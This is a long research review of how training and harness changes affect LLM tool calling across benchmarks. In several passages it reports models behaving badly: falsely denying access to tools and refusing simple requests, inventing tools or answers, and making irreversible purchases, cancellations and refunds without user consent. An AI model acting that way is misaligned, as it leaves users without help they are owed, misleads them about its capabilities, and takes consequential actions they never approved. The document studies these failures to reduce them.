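All three graded rewards give high scores to a call that would book a flight on the wrong date. This does no harm if another answer in the group has the right date, because the correct call then scores above average and the wrong one is likely to score below it. If every answer has the wrong date, the scores don't push the model towards the right one. Partial credit can therefore teach a model the structure of a call quickly, but the model learns exact values only if it sometimes gets them right by itself.

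An exact comparison can also be too harsh. In one of Ni and colleagues' examples, the model wrote "a4" for a paper size where the reference had "A4". An all-or-nothing reward gave it zero, while their reward gave it full credit. But their reward scores text by the words it shares with the reference, so "New York LaGuardia" would earn two thirds of the credit when the reference is "New York JFK".

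Ni and colleagues compared the rewards on the distilled 0.6B model:

| Reward | Berkeley v3 | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (distillation only) | 49.6 | 39.0 |
| All or nothing | 51.1 | 35.7 |
| ToolRL | 48.6 | 40.5 |
| STAR | 51.7 | 53.0 |

The choice of reward made little difference on the Berkeley leaderboard but a large one on ACEBench, where the all-or-nothing reward led to worse results than no reward training. The ToolRL reward improved one score slightly and lowered the other. *GenesisFunc* likewise found that training Qwen3-8B on ToolRL's published examples raised its Berkeley scores by less than a point. Both results come from researchers promoting a rival method, and the first covers only a very small model, but they give little support to the idea that every graded reward beats a strict one.

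A strict pass-or-fail reward can work if the model already succeeds occasionally. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, first trained a 35B model on examples. They then had it attempt each new task 16 times and kept the 653 on which it succeeded once or twice. Training on these with the pass-or-fail reward raised the model's average score on seven benchmarks from 41.0 to 43.2.

### Overfitting to one call format

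Ordinary supervised fine-tuning had a very different effect on the 0.6B model in Ni and colleagues' study. Its ACEBench score collapsed from 27.2 to 2.1. The training examples wrote calls in JSON, a common data format, while ACEBench asks for calls that look like Python code. In simplified form, the model had learned to write the first of these lines, and the benchmark accepts only the second:

```
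{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}
get_weather(city="Paris")
```

Ni and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. The tuned model kept to the JSON format even when the prompt asked for another. On the Berkeley leaderboard, where it could keep using the familiar format, its score fell by less than 3 points. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) tested a 1.5B model on unfamiliar tools, both in the familiar format and in a new one. It also found that standard fine-tuning tied the model to the syntax of its training data. Functionary's low scores on the invoice tasks may have the same cause.

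Formatting can also inflate a gain. The full STAR training added 25.8 points on ACEBench but only 4.4 on the Berkeley leaderboard. Part of the larger gain probably comes from following ACEBench's format instructions better. That skill is useful because harnesses use different formats, but it is not the same as choosing better tools or arguments.

Training can also suppress tool use and then restore it. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examined a 32B model that its developers had specialised in writing proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The specialised model's accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard was close to zero. The researchers then trained it on examples of a single tool for searching Lean's library, with calls in an XML-like format. Its accuracy on the leaderboard largely recovered, even though the tools there were unrelated and the calls were in JSON. A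 small number of examples was enough, and using 1,000 or 18,000 added little.

So few examples about one tool could hardly have taught the model to call hundreds of others. The model must have kept most of the ability, and the examples made it use that ability again. This may also explain some of the large gains from small training sets in other experiments, and it would explain why adding more data helped only a little.

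### Better tool choice, but not better arguments

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolCall*, used a much larger training set of 390,060 examples, mostly from ten public datasets. They tested Qwen3-8B on requests from seven public benchmarks, with 20 tools to choose from for each request. On requests that needed one call, the share where the model chose the right tool rose from 66.9% to 92.9%, but the share where it got both the tool and all its arguments exactly right rose only from 19.8% to 27.1%.

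Dividing the second figure by the first gives the accuracy of the arguments when the model chose the right tool, which was 29.6% before training and 29.2% after. On these requests, the whole improvement in complete calls came from choosing the right tool more often. The newly correct choices may have been on harder requests, which could hide some progress on arguments. The exact comparison is also strict, but a more lenient one that accepts similar wording also shows no improvement, with 55% before training and 52% after.

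Most of the untuned model's selection errors came from the distractors. When the prompt listed only the tools a request needed, the model chose correctly 96.1% of the time without any training. The tuned model chose the expected tool far more often than Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which did so in 58.8% of these requests. Claude is a capable model, so it probably understood some of the requests it was marked wrong on. Several of the 20 listed tools may suit a request, but only one is counted as correct. Training on public datasets can teach a model which tool their authors tend to prefer, which raises its score without making it more useful elsewhere.

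The results were better on requests that needed several calls. Training raised the share of these requests for which the model chose every tool correctly from 22.7% to 80.7%, and the share of calls that were completely correct from 38.1% to 66.6%. However, neither the tuned model nor any of the commercial models chose every tool correctly in any multi-turn conversation.

### Training the same way at 8B, 35B and 744B

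Dong and colleagues covered the widest range of model sizes. They collected more than 200,000 records of agents using tools, the most valuable of which came from real services, and looked for pairs of consecutive calls in which the second used the first one's output, acted on the same object or recovered from its failure. These links formed a map of which tools work together. A program followed random paths through the map and ran each tool, backing up whenever a call failed. A language model turned each successful chain into a request that did not mention the tools or their order. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, attempted the requests, and the researchers kept only the attempts that passed automatic checks of the results.

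This method is more demanding than inventing a conversation because every training task has at least one solution that ran. The final set contained 34,376 examples. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Model | Berkeley v4 | AutomationBench | SkillsBench | OfficeQA Pro | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 65.3 | 0.0 → 32.3 | 0.1 → 3.9 | 3.0 → 12.0 | 7.2 → 19.6 |
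| Qwen3.6-35B | 60.0 → 74.3 | 8.2 → 45.8 | 30.7 → 42.4 | 45.9 → 48.9 | 23.0 → 41.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B) | 75.6 → 78.4 | 29.3 → 54.7 | 56.7 → 67.8 | 56.9 → 67.1 | 44.6 → 56.6 |

On the Berkeley leaderboard, the gain from training shrinks from 22.5 points to 14.3 and then 2.8 as the models get larger, so training made size matter less there. The average gain over all seven benchmarks doesn't fall steadily, at 12.4, 18.0 and 12.0 points. Most of the other benchmarks involve long office or business tasks, on which even the largest model had plenty of room to improve. Liang and colleagues also found no steady decline when they trained Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 14B on 20,000 examples each, and tool choice improved most at 8B. Whether training narrows the gap between small and large models therefore depends on the test and on how well the larger models already do.

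The tuned 8B model beat the untuned 35B model on the Berkeley leaderboard and on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, but remained far behind it on SkillsBench and OfficeQA Pro. Questions about long office documents require reading and reasoning, and examples of tool calls apparently cannot teach a small model much of either. Comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of size, because the three models come from different families or generations.

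The 744B result matters most for the dispute about scaling. GLM-5.2 was already very large and had scored 75.6 on the Berkeley leaderboard, yet one further pass of targeted training raised its average by 12 points, so size and general training had evidently left it with much still to learn about using tools. The gain put it level with Claude Opus 5 and above both its successor, GLM-5.3 (53.8), and Kimi K3 (49.7), which had written its training examples. Since it outscored Kimi K3, it can't simply have copied that model's ability, although it may have benefited from training only on Kimi K3's successful attempts.

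### Conversations with several turns

A user who asks for a cinema ticket rarely tells the agent to look up the showtimes first. Crouse and colleagues wanted training examples with such unstated steps, without needing a working booking system to run the calls. They therefore reversed the usual order by having a model write a chain of calls, in which one call used another's output, and then a request that mentioned only some of them. To check each example, they gave a model only the request and the tools, and discarded the example if the model did not reproduce the final calls. They also replaced the function names with random strings so that the trained model could not rely on memorised names.

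They trained three models on 5,000 examples and tested them on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 22.5% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 35.5% |

The gains range from 4 to 26 points, slightly wider than the 6 to 25 given in the paper's text, and the weakest model gained the most. Untuned Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same size, scored 37.0% on the same test, higher than any of the three after training. A developer with an older model would therefore have gained as much by switching to a newer one as by doing the special training, though the newer model's own post-training probably included tool calls.

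The unstated steps did help. With 2,000 examples, the Llama model scored 28.5%, compared with 24.5% when every request spelled out all its calls.

Such gains can carry over poorly to τ-bench. Crouse and colleagues compared five versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on a different synthetic dataset. All five improved on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks and on τ-bench's retail tasks, but they got worse on its airline tasks, falling from 26% before training to between 10% and 23%. The version with the best leaderboard score (40.3%) scored 16% on the airline tasks. One possible cause is that some airline requests break the rules, and an agent passes those tasks by leaving the database unchanged. A model that has learned to make more calls may fail them, even if each call is well formed.

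Salesforce's xLAM-2 models, which range from 1B to 70B, show how much size still matters after identical training. *APIGen-MT* (2025) describes how the company made their data. A model drafts a task together with the correct actions, a committee of other models reviews the draft, and a simulated user and agent then act it out. The paper reports that some of the smaller xLAM-2 models beat larger ones in multi-turn tasks. That did not hold at the bottom of the range, where Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *TinyLLM*, ran the two smallest models on the Berkeley leaderboard:

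| Model | Single-turn, developers' questions | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2 1B | 72.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no xLAM training | 80.0% | 16.9% |
| xLAM-2 3B | 88.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, no xLAM training | 82.6% | 35.3% |

The specialised 3B model clearly beat a larger general model, but the specialised 1B model lost to a general 1.7B model. The two xLAM-2 models are 16 points apart on single-turn questions and 47 points apart on multi-turn tasks, so here too, much of the benefit of size doesn't show up in a single-turn test.

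### The case for small specialised models

Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA argued in 2025 that small language models are the future of AI agents. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) surveys the evidence for this position. Sharma and Mehta argue that most of an agent's work consists of narrow, repetitive steps with a fixed output format, such as extracting an order number and passing it to a function. A model for these steps has to be accurate within that format but does not need broad knowledge. They estimate that models of roughly 1B to 12B parameters cost 10 to 30 times less than large models for common agent calls. They recommend collecting 10,000 to 50,000 successful runs, training a small model on each type of task, and sending only the difficult requests to a large model.

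Sharma and Mehta also claim that accuracy in tool use depends more on correct arguments and following the schema than on parameter count. This is close to circular, since correct arguments are a large part of what accuracy means, and parameter count may help produce them. The training experiments are better evidence. An 8B model overtook a 32B model from its own family on the Berkeley leaderboard after half an hour of training, and *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* found that tuned 3B models did about as well as 7B ones on its own test.

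The evidence that training makes calls more reliable is much stronger for familiar tools than for new ones. In the International Tool Calling study, training raised the precision of Qwen2.5-7B's calls by 47.9 points on the dataset's own test, but the Qwen2.5 models gained at most 18.1 points on outside benchmarks. *FinToolSyn* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on conversations about financial tools. The 8B model gained 3.9 points on the Berkeley leaderboard but nothing on τ-bench. The 14B model gained 5 points on τ-bench.

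Training in a realistic setting can carry over further. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) used rewards to train a model in one simulated company. The model improved by 7.4 points on retail tasks from a successor to τ-bench, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, which covers 604 tools in 32 applications. These gains on unfamiliar tools are useful, but the trained model still failed about three quarters of the Toolathlon tasks.

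The variety of tools in the training set seems to matter more than the number of examples. Dong and colleagues' 35B model scored 8.2 on AutomationBench without their training and 25.2 after training on a sixteenth of their examples. When they used examples from only a sixteenth of their tool environments, it scored 9.2, and with an eighth of the environments it scored 33.8. This is a problem for narrow specialisation, because a model trained only on one firm's tools gets little of the variety that helps with new ones.

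An airline that uses the same 13 functions for years could accept that limitation and retrain the model whenever a function changes. The airline would still need to know which requests to pass to a larger model. In Sharma and Mehta's design, the software accepts a small model's call if it matches the schema and the model's uncertainty is low. If the model confidently misread the date, the call would pass both checks.

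## Experiments that train models to abstain and to recover from errors

A traveller might ask an airline's agent for tomorrow's weather, or ask to change a flight without saying which one. If the agent has no weather tool, it should say that it can't help with the first request, and it should answer the second by asking which flight the traveller means. A training set made up only of correct calls contains neither response, so a model can fit the data by always calling a tool. The set also contains no failed calls to recover from.

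Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by training models on requests that no tool can fulfill, requests with missing details, deliberately broken tools, and corrected versions of failed runs, and by rewarding models for recovering from errors.

### A simulated office

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office called EffectWorld, with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has a label stating whether it computes something, reads data, makes a change the user can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. A program replays each run and uses the labels to check whether the agent reached the goal, changed nothing else and got the user's consent before any irreversible call.

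They trained Qwen3-4B on about 21,000 examples, of which 5,976 came from the office and the rest from public datasets of tool conversations. Its success on office tasks rose from 53% to at least 99% with every version of the training data. Outside the office, the trained models differed widely. The table gives their scores on the Berkeley leaderboard and the number of irreversible calls they made without consent in 547 tasks from an online shop, which used tools that were not in their training data. Each of the last three versions differs in one way from the version without refusals.

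| Training data | Developers' questions | Requests no tool fits | Users' questions | Multi-turn | Average | Calls without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 76.2 | 21.9 | 68.7 | 7 |
| Raw | 31.4 | 95.8 | 58.2 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 37 |
| Refusals removed | 84.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 26.6 | 65.7 | 24 |
| Missing-tool tasks | 87.0 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 26.4 | 66.5 | 42 |
| Labels in tool descriptions | 85.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 25.4 | 65.6 | 19 |
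| Near-miss requests | 86.7 | 89.6 | 77.9 | 25.6 | 70.0 | 64 |

The model trained on the raw data answered 374 of 400 simple questions without calling a tool, although the untuned model had called one every time. In 255 of these answers, it denied having access to the tool in its prompt. About 780 of the public conversations contained such stock refusals, and the model had learned to use them widely. The same model solved 99.4% of the office tasks, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

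Removing 1,751 conversations with such refusals made the model call tools again, but too readily. It declined 180 of the 240 requests that no tool fitted, compared with 213 for the untuned model. When it called a tool by mistake, it typically chose the one closest in topic and made up any missing arguments. For example, it called an internal rate of return calculator when a user asked for the external rate, and a mortgage calculator when a user asked about compound interest.

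Kovalenko and Redchych trace this to the training data. Every public conversation that remained contained a tool call, and the office tasks that needed no call did not resemble any tool's function. The data therefore included no request that matched a tool's topic but not its function, so the model could fit the data by matching topics alone.

The first remedy removed the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks, so that the model had to decline. On the leaderboard, the model still declined exactly 180 requests. It had learned to decline when the necessary tool was missing, but the leaderboard always offers a tool with a plausible name.

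For the near-miss version, Kovalenko and Redchych took public requests that had led to a tool call, removed the tools supplied with them, and offered one to three others on a similar topic. The untuned model declined 3,831 of 6,000 such requests, and they added 1,500 of those refusals to the training data. The resulting model declined 215 of the 240 unsuitable requests.

Only this version had a higher average than the untuned model. All the versions gained on multi-turn tasks, but the others lost more elsewhere than they gained. The raw version lost on single-turn requests that needed a call, and the rest lost mostly on unsuitable requests. The near-miss examples removed the loss on unsuitable requests, so the multi-turn gain raised the average. The lead over the untuned model is small, at 1.3 points over these four scores and 0.2 points over a wider set of nine.

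Since the refusals came from the untuned model, the near-miss examples mainly preserved a judgement it already had from general post-training. The experiment shows that narrow tuning can damage a model's ability to abstain and that well-chosen examples can protect it, but it does not show that a model needs such examples to acquire the ability.

The near-miss version also made far more purchases, cancellations and refunds without asking. It handled only 7% of purchase tasks correctly, compared with 32% for the version trained without near-miss examples. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that training made the model better at choosing between calling a tool and declining, but worse at asking for confirmation before calls that need it. Writing the labels into the tool descriptions only slightly reduced the number of calls made without consent.

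Showing the model what not to do helped little. Continued training on 7,580 pairs of good and bad actions, with any of three methods, did not beat extra training on good examples alone, either in the shop or on unfamiliar office tasks. No version of the model ever asked which of two contacts with the same name the user meant, even though acting on a guess was one of the listed mistakes.

Smaller models may more easily lose the ability to abstain. After the same training without refusals, Qwen3-1.7B's score on unsuitable requests fell from 81.2% to 35.4%, though the score of Falcon3, a 3B model, was already low and hardly changed. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) reports a drop from 62.1% to 31.0% on English requests in a 2.6B model. Its developers think the likely cause is that they kept only training conversations with at least one tool call, but they have not retrained the model to check.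 Kovalenko and Redchych tested no model above 4B and trained most versions only once.

### Calling, asking and declining

Declining an incomplete request is often wrong, because the model could ask the user for the missing information. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) therefore tested models on 3,652 requests with four possible responses: call a tool, ask for missing information, admit being unable to help, or answer directly. Every request needed a tool, so any direct answer was made up. A language model created the harder cases by rewriting questions from the Berkeley leaderboard to leave out a required detail or to ask for something related that the tool could not do.

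Model size made little difference. Qwen2.5 gave the right type of response to 48.9% of requests at 3B, 50.9% at 7B and 49.2% at 72B. Llama 3.1 rose from 44.2% at 8B to only 46.1% at 70B, though it improved clearly on a measure that gives each type of response equal weight.

Training made a large difference, as these results for an 8B model show:

| Training | Right type of response | Correct calls (Berkeley) | Unsuitable requests declined (Berkeley) |
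|---|---|---|---|
| Public tool data | 49.1% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| Public tool data mixed with When2Call examples | 68.2% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Public tool data, then When2Call preferences | 70.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Training the model to imitate the examples made it too cautious, so it made fewer correct calls. Preference training gives the model a right and a wrong response to the same request and trains it to favour the right one. This did not reduce the 8B model's correct calls, though a 4B model still lost 3.9 points. The preference data also included pairs that contrasted a correct call with a corrupted one, so the method alone may not explain the advantage.

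According to the paper, GPT-4 models outperformed the tuned ones, but that claim compares scores from two different methods. When an AI judge scored all the models' free-form answers, the tuned 8B model got 66.1, GPT-4-Turbo 64.6 and GPT-4o 61.3. The tuned model had an advantage because the same procedure produced both its training data and the test.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, gave the model two alternatives to calling a tool, `ChangeTools` and `TalkToUser`. Their method, Relign, first trained the model to imitate 10,000 examples, of which 4,000 were unchanged, 3,000 had unsuitable tools swapped in and 3,000 had a required detail hidden. The model then wrote ten candidate actions at each step of a task, and GPT-4o sorted them. Finally, preference training taught the model to rank a correct call above either alternative, and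 either alternative above a bad call.

The Relign experiments tested models on 348 ordinary tasks, 348 with unsuitable tools and 262 with missing details. Relign cut the share of bad calls, which included invented arguments and needless repeats, from 50.8% to 14.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49.2% to 17.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's share was 8.3%. The Llama and Qwen models had already trained on 5,000 examples of ordinary tool use, so the improvement came from something those examples lacked. Reward training aimed at task success left Llama's share at 52.9%. GPT-4o both chose the training pairs and graded the results, which may favour Relign somewhat.

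Xu and colleagues also tested model size and the amount of training data separately. When they trained Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 14B on the same 5,000 ordinary examples, the larger models made noticeably fewer bad calls. Training Llama on 5,000 ordinary examples instead of 1,000 raised its success rate but did not reduce bad calls. Size did not help Qwen2.5 in *When2Call*, perhaps because that paper measures only the decision to call, ask or decline, while Xu and colleagues counted every kind of bad call.

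### Invented tools after reasoning training

Rewards can also make a model worse at abstaining. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for 296 tools, then withheld the tool each request needed. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had one unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a weather question. An AI judge recorded a failure if the model invented a tool, called the unsuitable one or made up an answer.

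They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards on synthetic tasks that required several tool calls, once with written reasoning before each call and once without:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Failures with no tool | Failures with an unsuitable tool | Score on training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Rewards, no reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Rewards with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

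The model trained with reasoning became better at using the tools it did have. Its score on the leaderboard's basic multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a developer who looked only at those tasks would have seen an improvement.

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase in failures to reasoning, because the two training runs differed only in whether the model reasoned. But the model without reasoning also learned much less of the task, and it might have failed as often if it had learned as much. Training on mathematics problems, with no tools involved, also increased the failures, which rules out simple overfitting to tool calls. The mathematics problems and the synthetic tool tasks all had solutions, though, so the model was never rewarded for admitting that it couldn't solve one. The lack of that reward could explain the increase just as well as reasoning does.

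Released models show a similar pattern up to about a trillion parameters. Each row compares an ordinary version with its reasoning version.

| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 1T | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

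The reasoning version did worse in every pair. Within Qwen3, the larger model avoided most of the increase in failures when it had no tools, but size hardly helped when it had an unsuitable tool. The developers may have changed more than the reasoning between versions, so Qwen3's switchable thinking mode gives a cleaner comparison because the parameters stay the same. Turning it on raised failures with an unsuitable tool from 36.2% to 56.8% in the 8B model, but only from 46.6% to 50.7% in the 32B model.

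Instructing the trained Qwen2.5-7B not to use unlisted tools barely helped. Preference training reduced its failure rate when no tool was available from 90.2% to 55.8%, still well above the model's original rate, and lowered its score on the training task from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, but one attempt is too little evidence for that conclusion. The 8B model in *When2Call* learned to decline far more often without making fewer correct calls.

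### Where examples of recovery come from

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer support model that repeated the same call after an empty result in about 5–7% of cases, even after its developers had removed mistakes from its training data. It did this even when the harness returned a message that the call had already run. The researchers took conversations in which a call returned nothing, inserted two identical calls and added the harness's rejection message. They trained the model only on what came next, which was either ending the conversation or continuing the task. If the training objective had included the inserted calls, the model would have learned to repeat itself.

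Other projects use real failures. *ReTerm* (2026) restores the state in which an agent working at a computer's command line failed, has a stronger model continue from there, and keeps about 10,000 good recoveries. Because a mistake may come several steps before its first symptom, *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) returns a simulator to the suspected mistake, tries a correction, and keeps the correction only if the rerun gets further. *ReGRPO* (2026) instead starts with a successful action, changes it into a near miss with the wrong tool or argument, and runs it to get a real failure message.

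To train models to handle broken tools, developers replace a tool's real result with a fault. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) uses errors, truncated results and misleading results, and makes these faults harder to handle as training proceeds. *Agent-Reflex* draws its faults from 24,510 real error messages, which made up about 14% of the tool results its researchers logged.

### Recovery from broken tools

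For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) added faults such as timeouts, server errors and malformed results to existing tool conversations. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. The finished system also has a list of at least 55 typical failures, each with a recovery. When a tool fails, the system finds the most similar failure on the list and follows its recovery. The table shows the share of failures from which each model recovered.

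| Model | Untuned | Trained on successful runs | Recovery training | Recovery training and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

The headline gains are in the last column, so they reflect both training and a change to the harness. Recovery training alone clearly beat training on successful runs for three of the four models. It made no difference for Llama, whose whole advantage came from the lookup. The table cannot show how the benefit changes with size because the models come from different families.

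Vuddanti and colleagues report that the system also handles faults that are not on its list. But the recovery rates for these faults are identical to the main results for all four models, so they provide no separate evidence that recovery transfers to new faults. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the answers, which could reward a model for recovering in GPT-5's style.

After a fault, an agent should sometimes retry, sometimes switch to another tool, and sometimes stop because nothing will work. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that earlier training methods, including PALADIN, did not control which of these situations the model faced. If most faults in training have a remedy, a model may learn to persist when it should stop.

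### Recovery from the model's own bad calls

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models on their own mistakes. It builds on GRPO, the usual form of reward training for tool calls, which penalizes bad calls but gives the model no practice at correcting them. Fission-GRPO adds a second round, in which an error message is attached to a bad call and the model writes a new group of answers from that point. The message is a standard one if the format was wrong. If the contents were wrong, a tuned 32B model that has seen the correct call writes a realistic message without giving the answer away.

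| Qwen3 size | Berkeley multi-turn, untuned | With GRPO | With Fission-GRPO | τ-bench retail, GRPO → Fission-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 7.8% | 17.1% | 20.4% | 7.0% → 7.8% |
| 4B | 19.4% | 36.4% | 40.9% | 20.0% → 37.4% |
| 8B | 28.8% | 42.8% | 46.8% | 39.1% → 51.3% |

The share of tasks the 8B model completed after an error was 5.7 points higher than with GRPO, while the share it completed without any error was 1.75 points higher. The retail gains suggest that the training transfers to unfamiliar tools, except for the 1.7B model. Useful error messages mattered more than the extra practice. When every mistake produced the same generic message, the 8B model's leaderboard gain over GRPO fell from 4 points to 1.25.

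Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods after the same number of updates of the same size. Fission-GRPO scored 5.0 points higher after 432 updates and 2.4 points higher after 312, so extra updates do not explain its advantage. The comparison leaves out the compute used by the 32B model that wrote the error messages.

### Can ordinary training teach recovery?

General training may be enough to teach recovery, because an agent practising in a working environment meets plenty of errors anyway, and recovering from them lets it complete the task and earn the reward. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. In its experiment, two versions of a model each continued the same 191 runs from the point where a call had failed. The untrained version corrected the call in 27.2% of cases, and the version with ordinary multi-turn reward training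 did so in 41.4%.

Strong released models fit the same argument. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that OpenAI's Sol and Claude already completed the recoverable tasks, so recovery advice could help them little. Parameter count does not obviously explain this, since *SecondChance* (2026) found that one complete recovery took an average of 27 agent calls for Gemma-4-31B and 391 for the much larger but older Qwen3-235B. These models' developers do not disclose everything about the training, however, and it may include deliberate faults. In the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), adding gradually harder faults to a large model's ordinary agent training substantially improved its results in faulty environments without hurting them elsewhere.

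Training a model with faulty tools does not necessarily improve it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers made tools fail at random while training a 3B model. The model's final success rate barely changed, and a 10% tool failure rate slowed learning.

The reply is much weaker for abstention. Errors occur on their own in a working environment, but requests that no tool can serve appear only if someone includes them. When every training task has a solution, a model is never rewarded for declining. That would explain why reward training left Llama's bad calls unchanged in Xu and colleagues' experiment and made Qwen2.5-7B so much worse in Yin and colleagues'.

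None of these studies compares targeted recovery training with ordinary agent training in a live environment at equal compute. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but their GRPO baseline trained on 630 single decisions taken from correct conversations, so it never had to continue after its own mistake. A fair test would train both methods in the same environment and count the compute used by any teacher model. It should also include models larger than 8B, the largest size Zhang and colleagues trained, because a model that already recovers well may gain little from further training.

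## Experiments that change the interface around a fixed model

Many developers can't retrain the model they use, because the company that built it keeps the parameters private. They can still change the harness by restricting what the model may write, checking its calls before running them, shortening its list of tools, or asking for a script instead of separate calls. Experiments on these changes keep the parameters fixed, so any gain comes from the interface or from extra inference compute.

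### Constrained decoding, token by token

Suppose an airline's function takes two arguments, a cabin (economy or business) and a whole number of bags. The traveller wants business class and two bags, so the correct call contains:

```
{"cabin": "business", "bags": 2}
```

Before the model writes each token, the constraint software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The table uses invented probabilities, treats each value as a single token, and shows only the three positions where the model has a real choice.

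| Position | Model's own probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `{` 90%, "Sure" 10% | `{` 100% |
| Cabin | business 60%, economy 20%, premium 20% | business 75%, economy 25% |
| Bags | quotation mark 50%, 2 40%, 3 10% | 2 80%, 3 20% |

Without the mask, the model writes the correct call with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 21.6%. With it, the probability is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. At each position in the correct call, some share of the model's probability falls on allowed tokens. Masking divides the probability of the correct call by the product of these shares, which here is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36. No share can exceed 1, so the mask never makes the correct call less likely, as long as that call fits the schema and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same.

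The mask also makes silent errors more common. In this example, it reduces malformed outputs from 64% to zero but raises the share that are valid but wrong from 14.4% to 40%. A harness that rejected malformed calls and asked again would also end up with 60% correct calls, after an average of 2.8 attempts. The mask avoids the retries, but it does not make the model better at choosing cabins or bags.

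OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a commercial version. The software converts each schema into a grammar, which could take up to a minute the first time a complex schema was used, and then masks tokens as above. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A new GPT-4o model, trained to understand such schemas, matched it 93% of the time, and masking raised that to 100%. The two models differed in more than this training, so it may not explain all of the first gain, but the last 7 points came from masking alone. Those points matter on long tasks, because at 93% an agent would make 20 calls without a malformed one only 23% of the time.

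These figures measure only whether the output fits the schema, and OpenAI warned that the values in it could still be wrong. At the time, the guarantee also did not cover several calls written at once.

### Errors inside valid calls

Whether masking can replace a larger model depends on why the smaller one fails. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models on 14 tasks, three of which involved function calls. Masking made all outputs valid at every model size. The table shows how accurate the contents of those outputs were with the faster of two masking programs.

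| Model | Free output | Masked output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |

Masking helped the 1B Llama model far more than tripling its size did. Many of the errors were simple, such as writing a price as text. But one task needed both a web search and an email, and Qwen3-0.6B called only the search tool, with or without the mask. The schema required at least one call, so this was valid. The 1B Llama model made both calls under the mask and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." With only 14 tasks, one failure can change a score by up to 7 points, so the small differences mean little.

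Masking has nothing to repair when a model's calls are already well formed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a schema constraint changed Berkeley leaderboard accuracy by 0.0 points for the Llama and Mistral models it tested, whose calls were all valid without the constraint.

Restricting a model to a list of tools can prevent selection errors when the wrong tool is not on the list. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to solve programming problems and check its code with a tool called `run_tests`. On 22 of 100 problems, it instead tried to call the function it was supposed to be writing. A fuller tool description did not help, but strict schema enforcement eliminated these calls, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61.

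Forcing a model to pick a function name from a list does not prevent it from picking the wrong one. When *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested two models this way without any reasoning beforehand, the 1.5B model chose the wrong function in 24.5% of cases and the 7B model in 9.5%.

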